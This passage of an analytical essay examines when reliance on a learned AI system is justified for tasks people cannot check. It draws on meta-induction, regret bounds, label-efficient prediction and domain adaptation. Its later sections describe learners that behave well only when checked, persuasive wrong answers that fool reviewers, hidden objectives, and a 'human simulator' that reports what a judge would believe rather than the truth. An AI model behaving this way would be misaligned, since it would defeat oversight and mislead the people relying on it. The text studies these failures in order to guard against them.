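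Schurz limits his conclusion to what he calls predictively assessable spans of time, within which people can score predictions. He calls a generalization weak if it covers only such a span and strong if it covers the whole infinite future. Both kinds have the same record, so he concedes that meta-induction over success rates cannot justify moving from a weak generalization to a strong one. He thinks anyone who makes this move must appeal to simplicity, which he does not regard as a sign of truth, or to inference to the best explanation, which he considers harder to justify than induction.

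The same concession applies to tasks. "This learner works on every task that people can score" resembles a weak generalization, and "this learner works on every task" resembles a strong one. To test whether the learner is as accurate on uncheckable tasks as on checkable ones, people would need games that score it on uncheckable tasks. In the tornado example, people could detect the change from games about distant seasons. If the learner's accuracy fell from 0.9 to 0.1 exactly where people could no longer check its answers, they could not detect the drop from any game.

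Schurz makes a related concession about theories. Someone who uses Newton's laws to predict a planet's path has reason to believe the prediction, but meta-induction does not oblige them to believe in gravitational forces, which they cannot observe. A medical learner might similarly predict which patients will recover and also state what caused a past patient's death when no evidence of the cause remains. Its success at predicting recovery gives people a meta-inductive reason to act on its next forecast. They could accept that forecast and remain undecided about the cause of death.

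### Henderson's coin

Henderson rejects Schurz's second step even for a single prediction. She grants the large lead that Sterkenburg asks for, but finds that the argument still needs another premise. The premise is that if people are justified in applying one method to a situation, they are also justified in applying a second method that gives approximately the same result there.

In Henderson's counterexample, two people happen to make the same prediction, one by painstaking scientific reasoning and the other by flipping a coin. Their agreement doesn't justify flipping coins, because justification is supposed to rule out being right by luck. She allows that justification could pass from one method to another if there were good reason to expect them to agree. For example, a simplified version of a careful method might inherit its justification if it works in a relevantly similar way.

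Henderson denies that object-induction is related to meta-induction in this way. Meta-induction succeeds by using the successes of methods such as object-induction. Object-induction succeeds, if it does, because of how the world is structured. Schurz agrees on this last point, since he attributes object-induction's past success to regularities in the part of the world where people have applied it. Henderson concludes that meta-induction might get justification from object-induction, but not the reverse.

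Suppose a hospital combines the diagnoses of several methods by weighting them, and the result matches its learner's diagnosis because the learner has nearly all the weight. The hospital's guarantee comes from the weighting, while the learner's success comes from an inductive bias that suits the cases doctors could check. The hospital cannot infer from the matching diagnoses whether that bias also suits other cases.

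Replying in *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction* (2023), Schurz grants that the premise about approximation is too strong to be plausible, but holds that a much weaker one is enough for his argument. One way to weaken the premise would be to require that the methods agree because of the second method's record. In a pool with good methods, a coin would soon have almost no weight, so it could match the weighted prediction only by chance. A learner with 99% of the weight matches it because of the learner's past success, and will go on matching it until other methods catch up. Henderson could still say that this agreement gives no reason to expect the learner to succeed.

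Someone who needs only one prediction can avoid the dispute by following the meta-inductive strategy itself. If its prediction matches the learner's, they will do what the learner recommends without having to justify the learner separately. The dispute matters more to someone who wants to rely on the learner alone. A hospital that keeps scoring its specialists and its other software can turn to them if the learner gets worse. If it dismisses the specialists and cancels the software because the learner has always been best, it loses the comparison and the guarantee that depends on it.

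### The best of a bad lot

Even a justified strategy may predict badly. Schurz calls a method reliable if its success rate exceeds some threshold that is better than chance, and optimal if no available method does better. Optimality is the weaker property, since a method can be optimal merely by being what he calls the "best-of-a-bad-lot". Suppose four methods predict which of two treatments will work, and they are right 48%, 50%, 51% and 53% of the time. An access-optimal forecaster will eventually do about as well as the best of them, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. *Does Meta-induction Justify Induction* (Pitts, 2023) describes the whole tradition from Reichenbach to Schurz as one in which no method is guaranteed, or even likely, to work.

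Schurz defends the weaker standard in a later book, *Optimality Justifications*. Pettigrew (2024) explains in *Gerhard Schurz's Optimality Justifications* that the defence rests on the idea that being rational means doing the best one can within one's constraints. The book extends this style of argument from induction to deductive logic and inference to the best explanation. Schurz also wants justifications that people can recognize from their own point of view. The externalist could not offer such a justification to doctors who had to decide whether to follow a learner.

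Pettigrew adds that Schurz claims this justification only for domains where induction has a record of success. The theorem does not settle whether uncheckable tasks belong to the same domain as checkable ones, so people have to decide that themselves, just as the externalist had to decide which answers come from a single process.

Schurz also distinguishes using a method from believing what it predicts. If the best method is only slightly better than guessing, he thinks a rational person will still use it but suspend judgment about whether its prediction is true. A doctor who must choose between two treatments may as well use the method that is right 53% of the time, but this gives the doctor little reason to believe that the chosen treatment will work.

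People can sometimes estimate how reliable a method is, as well as learn that it is the best available. Schurz proposes a further game in which the events to predict are the success rates of methods. If a learner succeeds with a stable probability, meta-induction can estimate that probability from the learner's record. Schurz insists that this is consistent with his denial that anyone can prove reliability in advance, since the estimate depends on observations. For tasks humans cannot check, nobody can test whether the probability is stable.

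### When a user can decline

The patient in Reichenbach's comparison will die without the operation, so any chance of success is reason enough to operate. Someone deciding whether to rely on a learner may be in a different position. Suppose they gain b if the learner's answer is right, lose L if it is wrong, and lose nothing if they decline to use it.

| | The operation would work, or the answer is right | The operation would fail, or the answer is wrong |
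|---|---|---|
| Patient has the operation | lives | dies |
| Patient refuses | dies | dies |
| User relies on the answer | gains b | loses L |
| User declines | no change | no change |

The patient can choose the operation without knowing any probabilities, because it is better in one column and no worse in the other. Relying on the answer is better in one column but worse in the other, so the user needs to know how likely the answer is to be right before choosing.

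Schurz's own account includes a condition of this kind. His optimality principle applies to someone who is practically forced to act as if they preferred one of the probability distributions that the available methods provide. He says such a person should adopt the meta-inductive distribution as their own degrees of belief. He argues that suspending judgment is not a real alternative when a belief affects what people do, because they have to act somehow.

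A user who declines need not act as if they preferred any particular distribution in the pool. Schurz could say that declining is also an action, so the user is still acting on a degree of belief. But they might decline because the answer is only 90% likely to be right, because it is only 20% likely, or because they have no definite probability in mind. The principle applies more naturally to someone who must bet on every question, as the players in the prediction game do.

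### The probability that makes reliance worthwhile

Let p be the probability that the learner's answer is right. Relying on it has an expected value of pb − (1 − p)L, and declining has a value of 0. Reliance therefore pays only if

pb − (1 − p)L > 0, or equivalently p > L/(b + L).

If b = 1 and L = 99, relying on an answer is worthwhile only if it is more than 99% likely to be right. Relying on a learner that is right 95% of the time would then lose 4 units per answer on average, since 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 99 = −4. If L were 1, the threshold would be 0.5, and the same learner would be well worth using.

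If declining has its own value, d, the condition becomes p > (L + d)/(b + L). If the user could instead consult a specialist for an expected gain of 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.99 to 0.995. If declining means a delay with a value of −9, the threshold falls to 0.90. For the patient, refusing the operation is as bad as a failed operation, so d = −L and the threshold is zero. Reichenbach could leave out the probability of success because any probability above zero was enough in his example.

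Neither vindication nor meta-induction gives a value for p. Reichenbach's posits are blind, meaning that they come with no assessment of how likely they are to be right. A regret bound limits how much more the forecaster can lose than the best method in the pool, and adding the same amount to the losses of the forecaster and every method leaves the regret unchanged. The bound is therefore the same whether the best method is right 99.9% or 60% of the time.

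A track record can supply p for checkable tasks, given enough data and the assumption that future tasks will be like past ones. Suppose that a learner was right on 995 of 1,000 checked tasks, so that its estimated accuracy is 99.5%, just above the threshold of 0.99. For an uncheckable task, the user must also consider whether the inductive bias still works. Suppose they are 75% confident that it does, and that the learner would be right half the time if it didn't. Then

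p = 0.75 × 0.995 + 0.25 × 0.5 ≈ 0.87,

and relying on the learner would lose about 12 units per answer on average. To reach the threshold, the user would need to be about 99% confident that the bias works on uncheckable tasks. Further successes on checkable tasks cannot raise their confidence that far if it has already reached its limit.

A user could try to avoid probabilities by adding declining to the pool. Schurz has extended his results to games in which people choose actions, so the user could weight "always rely" against "always decline" by their past results. Compared with a right answer, declining loses 1 unit and a wrong answer loses 100. Once the losses are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the general bound for two options and 10,000 decisions is about 0.015, or 1.5 in the original units. The user could therefore do 1.5 units per decision worse than someone who always declined,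 which is more than the 1 unit that a right answer gains over declining. The bound falls below 1 unit only after about 21,700 decisions, or about 3,500 if the user fixes the number of decisions in advance. These bounds are on expected loss, and they assume that the user chooses at random according to the weights and finds out each time whether the learner was right.

### Average regret and a single error

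Regret bounds limit the total or average loss over many rounds, so they do little to limit the damage from any one error. In a game of 10,000 rounds, a loss of 1 in a single round raises the average by 0.0001. That small increase is appropriate if a loss of 1 represents a minor inconvenience, but if it represents a disaster that ends the game, the forecaster has no more rounds in which to recover.

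The alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes low-stakes from high-stakes situations, which helps show when good average performance is enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and only about a system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The system may behave badly for a while when it meets a new kind of input, but retraining will correct it before the errors add up to much. In a high-stakes situation, one or a few decisions could do irreversible harm before anyone retrains the system.

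He makes this precise with a bound like those for meta-induction. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can matter, k the number of decisions that pass before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the system's total value to fall short of a well-behaved system's by at most a constant times ρk√T. Suppose the constant is 1, T is a million, k is 100, and each decision is worth at most 1 unit, so ρ is 1. The permitted shortfall is then 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 units, a tenth of the million at stake. But if one decision could destroy the whole million, ρ would be a million and the permitted shortfall 100 billion units, so the bound would allow the system to lose everything.

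Christiano assumes low stakes to isolate an easier part of the problem, finding a good objective for training, and does not expect real situations to be low-stakes in general. Even under this assumption, people need to be able to tell good decisions from bad ones when they retrain. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. An AI system could still make things much worse, one step at a time, if nobody understood what the steps were doing. Low stakes therefore do not remove the difficulty of uncheckable tasks, because people will not correct a mistake they do not recognize, however small it is.

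Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, lacks safe feedback loops, because developers might discover only after releasing a system that they had wrongly judged it safe. This makes alignment research a high-stakes case, and developers who use AI agents to assess the safety of new systems would need the agents to be right the first time.

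Bowkis and colleagues have in mind an assessment of the probability that the next system is not pursuing a hidden objective. This probability can be compared with the threshold, but it is easy to overestimate. They describe ten research papers that each seem to show that a system is safe but share an assumption nobody has noticed. Suppose that the system is dangerous only if all ten papers are mistaken, and that each has a 10% chance of being mistaken. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of danger would be one in ten billion. If all ten papers depend on the same assumption, and are mistaken exactly when it is false, the chance is 10%. The probability that the system is safe is then 0.9, and with b = 1 and L = 99 the developers should not deploy it.

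## Guarantees when the outcomes of some tasks are never revealed

The regret bounds for meta-induction apply to forecasters who learn the outcome of every round. When people use a learner on tasks they cannot check, they never learn some of the outcomes, so the bounds no longer guarantee anything about performance, even on average.

### Two methods with the same perfect record

Suppose a tax office wants to predict which tax returns understate the taxpayer's income. The outcome is 1 if a return understates income and 0 if it doesn't. Auditors can check most returns, but some involve accounts in countries that share no bank records, and nobody will ever find out whether those returns understate income. The office consults two methods that have both been right about every return auditors could check. On the returns they can't check, one method always predicts 1 and the other always predicts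 0.

Let q be the fraction of returns with foreign accounts. Whatever rule the office uses to combine the two methods, its regret can be as high as q/2 per return.

1. Consider two possible worlds. In one, every foreign return understates income, and in the other, none does. The office sees the same things in both, so it makes the same predictions in both.
2. If it predicts p for a foreign return, its absolute loss is 1 − p in one world and p in the other. These add up to 1.
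3. Over n returns, the office's total losses in the two worlds therefore add up to at least qn.
4. In each world, one of the two methods has made no mistakes, so the office's regret is simply its loss.
5. Since the two regrets add up to at least qn, one of them is at least qn/2, which is q/2 per return.

If a fifth of the returns have foreign accounts, q is 0.2 and the regret is at least 0.1 per return in one of the worlds. The table is for an office that predicts every checkable return correctly.

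| Average prediction on foreign returns | Regret per return if all understate income | Regret per return if none does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

Processing more returns does not lower the figure of 0.1 if the office never learns the outcomes of the foreign returns. If it learned every outcome, the best bound for two methods would fall from about 0.006 per return after 10,000 returns to about 0.0006 after a million.

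The exponentially weighted rule does as well as any rule can here. If it skips the returns without outcomes, the two methods keep equal weights, so it predicts 0.5 for every foreign return and has a regret of about 0.1 in both worlds. Randomizing does not help, since the expected loss is the same. The rule's usual regret bound still holds for the checkable returns alone.

The problem can be worse with other kinds of prediction. If each question has K possible answers, and K methods with perfect records each give a different answer on the unchecked questions, the expected rate of extra mistakes is at least q(1 − 1/K) in some world. For a hundred possible answers and q = 0.2, that is 0.198. Under logarithmic loss, a Bayesian mixture of two methods never has a total regret above ln 2, or about 0.69, if it sees every outcome. If some outcomes stay hidden, its regret can be at least q ln 2 per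 round, or about 139 over a thousand rounds when q = 0.2.

The minimum regret depends on how much the methods disagree. If they predict 0.9 and 0.6 for the foreign returns instead of 1 and 0, the same argument gives q(0.9 − 0.6)/2, or 0.03. If they agree completely, the office can copy them and have no regret on those returns, even if both are wrong.

Sometimes people can check one aspect of a task but not another. A tax office might discover that a return is wrong without ever learning whether the taxpayer made an honest mistake or committed fraud. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, give an example with this structure. It has three outcomes and three actions, each action is right for one outcome, and the forecaster cannot tell the second outcome from the third. No strategy can guarantee doing as well as the best action. But a strategy can guarantee doing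 about as well in the long run as the action for the first outcome or the average of the other two actions, whichever is better. In the tax example, the office could do about as well in the long run as the better of always predicting "accurate" and the average of always predicting "mistake" and always predicting "fraud".

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi also report that in games with finitely many actions and outcomes, where the forecaster sees only a signal, either some strategy brings the average regret down to zero at a rate of at least n^(−1/3), or the total regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. At the n^(−1/3) rate, reducing the average regret by a factor of ten takes a thousand times as many rounds.

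### Checking rounds at random

Forecasters can predict well without seeing most outcomes if the ones they see are chosen at random. Helmbold and Panizza proposed label-efficient prediction, a variant of the prediction game in which a forecaster learns an outcome only by asking for it and can't ask often. In *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction*, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005) determined matching upper and lower bounds on how well a forecaster can do in this game.

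Suppose there are N methods and n rounds, and the forecaster can check about m outcomes. A simple strategy, from Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook, is to toss a biased coin in each round to decide whether to check the outcome.

1. In each round, the forecaster picks a method at random, with probabilities proportional to the methods' weights, and follows its advice.
2. The forecaster then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability ε = m/n.
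3. If it lands heads, the forecaster checks the outcome and divides each method's loss by ε. If it lands tails, every method's loss counts as zero for that round.
4. The forecaster updates the weights exponentially, using these adjusted losses.

Dividing by ε makes up for the unchecked rounds. If ε is 0.01, a mistake counts as 100 when the forecaster catches it and as 0 otherwise, so on average it counts as 0.01 × 100 = 1. If a method makes 500 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, the forecaster will catch about five, for a total of about 500.

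The adjusted losses are right on average, but they vary more than the real ones, and the forecaster pays for this in regret. An adjusted loss can be as large as 1/ε, and its square can average as much as 1/ε. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's proof shows that with a learning rate of η the total expected regret is at most

nη/(2ε) + (ln N)/η.

A high learning rate makes the first term large, because the weights react too strongly to a few adjusted losses. A low one makes the second term large, because the forecaster is slow to abandon bad methods. The sum is smallest when η = √(2m ln N)/n, and dividing by n then gives an expected regret per round of at most

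√(2 ln N / m).

For 10 methods and 1,000 checks, the bound is √(4.605/1,000), or about 0.07. It doesn't depend on the number of rounds, so it is the same whether the 1,000 checks come from 10,000 rounds or from a million, in which case 99.9% of the outcomes are never revealed. The tax office that can check 80% of a million returns but none of the foreign ones has 800 times as many checks, yet its regret can be 0.1 or more.

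The 0.07 figure is an average over the coin tosses, so an unlucky series of tosses could lead to more regret. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi also prove a bound that holds with any chosen probability. For 10 methods, 1,000 checks and a probability of 95%, this bound is about 0.59 per round, which is hardly useful. With 100,000 checks, it falls to about 0.06.

The fraction of rounds that the forecaster checks can shrink towards zero. According to the textbook, the average regret can still vanish in the long run if the number of checks in n rounds grows faster than log(n) log log(n), which itself grows very slowly.

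### Why every task needs some chance of a check

A forecaster may check some rounds more often than others. If the chance of checking round t is εₜ, and the forecaster divides the losses in that round by εₜ, the same proof gives a total expected regret of at most

√(2 ln N × Σ 1/εₜ),

where the sum runs over all the rounds. Suppose a tax office has 10 methods and a million returns, and it audits domestic returns with a probability of 1 in 100. A fifth of the returns are foreign, and the office can sometimes get foreign records by going to court. The bound depends on how often it does so.

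| Chance of checking a foreign return | Expected number checked | Bound on regret per return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,000 | 0.021 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 0.036 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 0.098 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0 | none |

Even 200 court cases would give the office a useful guarantee for all 200,000 foreign returns. If a return has no chance of being checked, 1/εₜ is infinite and dividing by that chance no longer works. No other method works either, because the two-method argument applies to every rule.

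A task that nobody will ever check is therefore not a problem in itself. Suppose the office can no longer audit a fifth of its returns because a fire destroyed their files, and each file had the same independent 20% chance of burning, whatever was in it. The surviving returns are then a fair guide to the lost ones. If two methods disagree on 200 returns out of a thousand, the probability that all 200 of those files burned, leaving only returns on which the methods agree, is 0.2^200, or about 1 in 10^140. Foreign accounts are different because the return shows whether it involves one, so a method can treat those returns differently from the rest.

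The guarantee also depends on nobody knowing in advance which rounds the forecaster will check. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi allow the outcomes to depend in any way on past coin tosses, but not on the next one. A method that could tell when a check was coming could give its best answers only in those rounds.

The coin's bias can also change from round to round. In *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023) make it depend on how far the methods disagree. If a fraction x of the total weight is on methods that predict 1, their forecaster checks the outcome with a probability of about 4x(1 − x), plus a small amount that depends on the learning rate. This is about 0.36 when 90% of the weight is on one side and about 0.04 when 99% is. They prove that this forecaster has the same bound on expected regret as one that checks every round. If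 one method is better than all the others by an expected margin of Δ in every round, the forecaster makes only about √n/Δ² checks in n rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million rounds and a margin of 0.5, that is about 4,000 checks.

Checks are most useful where methods with good records disagree. In the tax example, the two methods have equal weights and always disagree about the foreign returns, so x is 0.5 and the formula gives a probability of 1 for checking each of these returns. The office should therefore check every foreign return, but it can't check any of them.

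### Outcomes that arrive late

Some tasks can be checked only later, but a forecaster can still have a guarantee on them if each outcome arrives within a fixed time. Suppose the office learns the outcome of each return only after it has made predictions for the next 99. It can appoint 100 clerks who take turns, so that the first handles returns 1, 101, 201 and so on. When a clerk's turn comes again, the outcome of that clerk's last return is known, so each clerk is playing an ordinary prediction game with a hundredth of the rounds.

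The bound for a game of n rounds with N methods is √(ln N/(2n)) per round. Each clerk has n/100 rounds, so the bound for each clerk, and hence for the office, is ten times larger. With 10 methods, the bound rises from about 0.011 to about 0.11 for 10,000 returns, and from about 0.001 to about 0.011 for a million. In general, a delay of k rounds multiplies the bound by √(k + 1), which slows learning but does not prevent it.

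A guarantee of low regret can fail even if every outcome eventually arrives. Suppose the delays keep growing, so that the office learns the outcome of return t only after predicting return 2t. After n returns, it has predicted the latest half without seeing any of that half's outcomes. Two methods could both have predicted the earlier half perfectly, then made opposite predictions on the later half. The two-method argument then applies with q = 0.5, and the office's regret at that point could be at least 0.25 per return.

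If the foreign countries share their bank records in ten years, the office will then learn which method was right about the foreign returns and can use it from then on. Its regret over the first ten years could still be as high as before, because it made those predictions without seeing the outcomes. If nobody knows whether the countries will ever share their records, the office can't count on any guarantee.

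### When people see only a signal

People who cannot check an answer may still have some information about it, such as a reviewer's opinion. *Strategies for prediction under imperfect monitoring*, by Lugosi, Mannor and Stoltz, studies forecasters who see neither the outcomes nor their own rewards, only a signal that may depend on the outcomes. Many mixtures of outcomes could produce the same signals, so the most a forecaster can guarantee is the reward from the choice with the best worst case across those mixtures. Rustichini had proved that some strategy achieves this in the long run, and Lugosi and colleagues give explicit strategies that a computer can run efficiently.

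One of their examples fits the choice between relying on a learner and declining to use it. Relying on a right answer scores 1, relying on a wrong answer scores 0, and declining always scores ½. The signal is whether a reviewer approves the answer.

| Answer | Reward for relying | Reward for declining | Chance that the reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| Wrong but persuasive | 0 | ½ | 1 − ε |
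| Plainly wrong | 0 | ½ | 0 |

Here ε is the chance that the reviewer sees through a persuasive wrong answer. Suppose it is 0.1 and the reviewer approves 98% of the answers. In the worst case, every wrong answer is persuasive, and 80% of the answers are right, since 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98. Relying on the learner therefore earns at least 0.8 on average, more than declining does. If the reviewer approves only 95%, as few as half the answers may be right, and relying on the learner guarantees no more than declining does.

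If the reviewer never sees through persuasive errors, ε is 0 and approval guarantees nothing, because the reviewer could approve every answer even if all of them were wrong. The calculation also depends on knowing ε. With an approval rate of 98%, the guaranteed share of right answers is 80% if ε is 0.1 but only 60% if it is 0.05. People can estimate ε only from persuasive errors exposed in some other way, and those may be easier to see through than unexposed ones.

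### Learning a bias from many tasks

Regret bounds hold for any sequence of events. Statistical learning theory relies on stronger assumptions, usually that new cases come from the same probability distribution as the old ones, but it gives guarantees about the new cases before anyone checks them.

Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, applies this idea to whole tasks. He represents a learner's bias as the set of hypotheses it will consider, and asks how the learner could learn a good set from experience. His central assumption is that all the tasks come from one "environment", a probability distribution over tasks. Learning then happens at two levels.

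1. Chance draws a number of tasks from the environment, and the learner gets labelled examples of each.
2. From a family of possible hypothesis sets, the learner chooses one that contains good solutions to the tasks it has seen.
3. Chance draws a new task from the same environment, and the learner uses some examples of it to choose a hypothesis from that set.

Baxter shows that a set of hypotheses that works well on enough tasks will probably also contain good solutions to new tasks from the same environment. In one experiment, he and Bartlett trained a similarity measure on 400 Japanese characters, then used it unchanged to learn 2,600 new ones.

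He also shows how experience with other tasks reduces the number of examples needed for each. For neural networks that learn features (the properties of the input they base their answers on), the number of training tasks needed grows in proportion to b, which measures the complexity of the possible sets of features. The number of examples needed per task grows as a + b/n, where n is the number of tasks and a reflects how many examples a learner would need if it already had the right features. Suppose that a is 50, b is 10,000 and the constants in the formula are 1. A learner with one task then needs 10,050 examples, one with 100 tasks needs 150 examples of each, and one with 10,000 tasks needs 51 of each.

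Baxter's theorem is consistent with the proof by Ebtekar and colleagues that learning from earlier problems cannot improve a bias when every sequence of problems counts equally. In Baxter's terms, counting them equally amounts to an environment in which every function is equally likely. The theorem still holds in that environment, but no small set of hypotheses does well on either the old tasks or the new ones.

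A simplified case gives an idea of the numbers. Suppose people compare 100 fixed learners on 1,000 tasks drawn independently from one environment, and each learner's loss on a task lies between 0 and 1. A standard inequality for averages of independent quantities, due to Hoeffding, shows that with 95% probability every learner's average loss on new tasks is within

√(ln(2 × 100/0.05)/(2 × 1,000)) ≈ 0.064

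of its average loss on the old ones. After a million tasks, the margin is about 0.002.

### How selection by checkability breaks the guarantee

A track record contains only tasks that people could check, so it is a sample from a narrower environment of checkable tasks rather than a random selection of all tasks. Baxter's theorem and the simplified bound therefore apply only to new checkable tasks. If the researchers had chosen the 400 Japanese characters with the fewest strokes, the theorem would have applied to other simple characters but not to complicated ones.

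Suppose 80% of all tasks are checkable and a learner has an error rate of 2% on them. Its overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.02 plus 0.2 times its error rate on the uncheckable ones. That could be anything from 1.6%, if the learner gets every uncheckable task right, to 21.6%, if it gets every one wrong. Collecting more checkable tasks makes the 2% estimate more precise but does not narrow this range.

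Even if all the tasks come from one environment, Baxter's guarantee is only that the learned set of hypotheses contains a good solution to a new task. The learner still needs labelled examples of the task to find that solution, and people cannot supply reliable labels if they cannot judge the answers.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe a dispute about a milder version of this problem. Learning theorists normally measure a learner's error on fresh draws from the distribution that supplied its training data, and these draws can include cases it has already seen. Wolpert prefers to count only unseen cases. In both approaches, any unseen case could have appeared in the training data, whereas an uncheckable task could never have appeared among the scored ones.

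People can correct for some kinds of selection. Suppose that small businesses file 40% of all returns but only 10% of the audited ones, and that a learner is wrong about 5% of small businesses and 1% of other taxpayers. Its error rate on the audited returns is 1.4%. Weighting each group by its share of all returns raises this to 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 1% = 2.6%. This amounts to dividing each observed loss by the chance of observing it, as in label-efficient prediction, and both methods fail when that chance is zero. None of the audited returns have foreign accounts, so no weight can give returns with foreign accounts their true share.

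Mohri's lecture slides, *Advanced Machine Learning*, treat correcting a biased sample as a special case of domain adaptation, the problem of training a learner on one kind of data and using it on another. In this special case, the same rule connects inputs to correct labels in both kinds of data. The tax returns meet this condition, since the same tax law decides whether a domestic or a foreign return understates income. But the office doesn't know what the foreign accounts contain and can't learn it from the domestic returns.

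### A bound for moving between domains

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) addresses the more general problem of learning with many labelled examples from a source domain (here, the checkable tasks) and few or none from a target domain (the uncheckable ones). For questions with two possible answers, it gives a three-part upper bound on how often a learner will be wrong on the target domain.

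The learner comes from a class of rules that it might have learned. Write C(h) for the error rate of a rule h on checkable tasks and U(h) for its error rate on uncheckable tasks. Similarly, write C(h, g) and U(h, g) for how often two rules h and g disagree on each kind of task. The bound is

U(h) ≤ C(h) + d + λ.

The number d is the largest difference between C(h, g) and U(h, g) for any two rules h and g in the class. (Ben-David and colleagues define their divergence as twice d and then halve it in the bound.) The joint error λ is the smallest value of C(g) + U(g) for any rule g in the class. If λ is small, some rule in the class works well on both kinds of task.

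The proof is short. Let g be the rule with the smallest total error. Then

U(h) ≤ U(h, g) + U(g)
≤ C(h, g) + d + U(g)
≤ C(h) + C(g) + d + U(g)
= C(h) + d + λ.

The first line holds because whenever h is wrong, either g is wrong too or the two rules disagree. The second line replaces disagreement on uncheckable tasks with disagreement on checkable ones, and the two differ by at most d. The third holds because two rules can disagree on a yes-or-no question only if one of them is wrong. The last line combines the errors of g into λ.

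Suppose a learner is wrong on 2% of checkable tasks, d is 0.05 and λ is 0.03. Then the learner is wrong on at most 10% of uncheckable tasks. People can measure the 2%. They can also estimate d, because measuring how often two rules disagree requires only the questions, not the right answers. The tax office has the foreign returns, so it can run any pair of rules on them and compare the rate of disagreement with the rate on domestic returns. But λ includes a rule's error rate on uncheckable tasks, which nobody can measure without knowing the answers. If λ might be as large as 0.5, the bound is 57%, which is too high to be useful.

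The two tax methods show how d and λ are related. Both predict domestic returns perfectly, but method A predicts 1 for every foreign return and method B predicts 0.

| Rules in the class | d | λ if all foreign returns understate income | λ if none does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With both methods in the class, d is 1 because they never disagree on domestic returns and always disagree on foreign ones. The bound is then 100%, which guarantees nothing. Dropping B from the class lowers d to 0, but the risk now lies in λ, which is 0 in one world and 1 in the other. The office can measure d, but it can't measure λ because it can't tell which world it is in.

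The same thing happens with larger classes. No task is both checkable and uncheckable, so a class flexible enough to fit any set of answers will contain two rules that agree on all the checkable tasks in a sample and disagree on all the uncheckable ones. Only a restricted class can keep d small, and the restriction is an inductive bias. Assuming that λ is also small means assuming that this bias suits the uncheckable tasks.

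People can also reduce d by changing what the learner sees. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, suggest that a good representation of the inputs is crucial for adapting a learner to a new domain. If the office removed every sign of a foreign account from the returns, foreign and domestic returns might look alike, and d would be close to zero. But suppose each foreign return then looks exactly like some domestic return with the opposite outcome. Any rule will give both the same answer and be wrong about one of them, so λ will be 1. The office would see that d had become small, but not that λ was 1.

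### The weakest assumption that would be enough

Baxter's theorem and the domain-adaptation bound both assume more than a user needs. To rely on one particular learner, a user need only assume that its error rate is not much higher on uncheckable tasks than on checkable ones. Let γ be the largest increase the user can tolerate. Suppose relying on the learner is worthwhile when its answers are more than 90% likely to be right. If it is right on 98% of checkable tasks, then γ is just under 8 percentage points. If the threshold is 99%, even an unchanged error rate is too high.

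This assumption can hold when the others fail. The uncheckable tasks may come from a different environment, and most rules in the learner's class may fail on them, as long as this learner's own error rate stays within the limit. If d and λ are known to be small, the assumption follows with γ = d + λ. However, for someone who already knows the error rate on checkable tasks, assuming that the increase is below γ means assuming that the learner is accurate enough on uncheckable ones. The assumption is therefore no easier to establish than the conclusion, but it does identify the quantity we need evidence about.

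When checking is possible but expensive, the best evidence comes from checking a few tasks chosen at random. Suppose the office goes to court over 300 randomly chosen foreign returns and finds that its learner was right about all of them. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The office can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1% across all the foreign returns it sampled from. Every one of those returns had a chance of being checked, so the office no longer needs to assume anything about how domestic and foreign returns compare.

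Outcomes that arrive late are weaker evidence because they are not a random sample. If one country opens its bank records, the office can compare them with its earlier predictions. Accurate predictions would make it more plausible that the learner also works for other countries, but the countries that open their records may be the ones where people hide the least money.

People can still look for disagreement between learners on tasks that nobody can ever check. Suppose two learners have equally good records and disagree on 30% of the uncheckable yes-or-no questions. One of them must be wrong on each of those questions, so their error rates add up to at least 30%, and at least one learner is wrong on 15% or more. If both are wrong on 2% of checkable tasks and γ is 8 percentage points, the assumption implies that each is wrong on at most 10% of the uncheckable ones. It is therefore false for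 at least one of them, though the disagreement alone doesn't show which. Agreement is less informative, because both learners may have made the same mistakes.

As with the collector's letters, the reason people cannot check a task also matters. If many taxpayers opened their foreign accounts soon after the office began to use the learner, they may have done so to avoid being caught. The office can check the timing without seeing any foreign bank records if taxpayers have to declare when they opened their accounts.

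## Choosing between inductive biases with the same track record

When two inductive biases have the same track record but disagree on uncheckable tasks, people need a reason other than the record to choose between them. The standard example is the choice between "green" and Goodman's "grue", which applies to green things first observed before a certain date and to blue things not observed before then.

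### Reporting the truth or matching the checker

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center published *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu on how to train an AI system to state what it knows about things people cannot observe. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the report's distinction between a "direct translator", which reports what the system internally represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence. If the system's internal representations are correct, the two give different answers exactly where the judge is wrong.

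Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the example of a learner that has to tell correct code from faulty code. Suppose a human engineer labels all the training examples correctly. The learner may come to predict whether code is correct, or what the engineer would say. Both predictors do perfectly in training, but they will give different answers about code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

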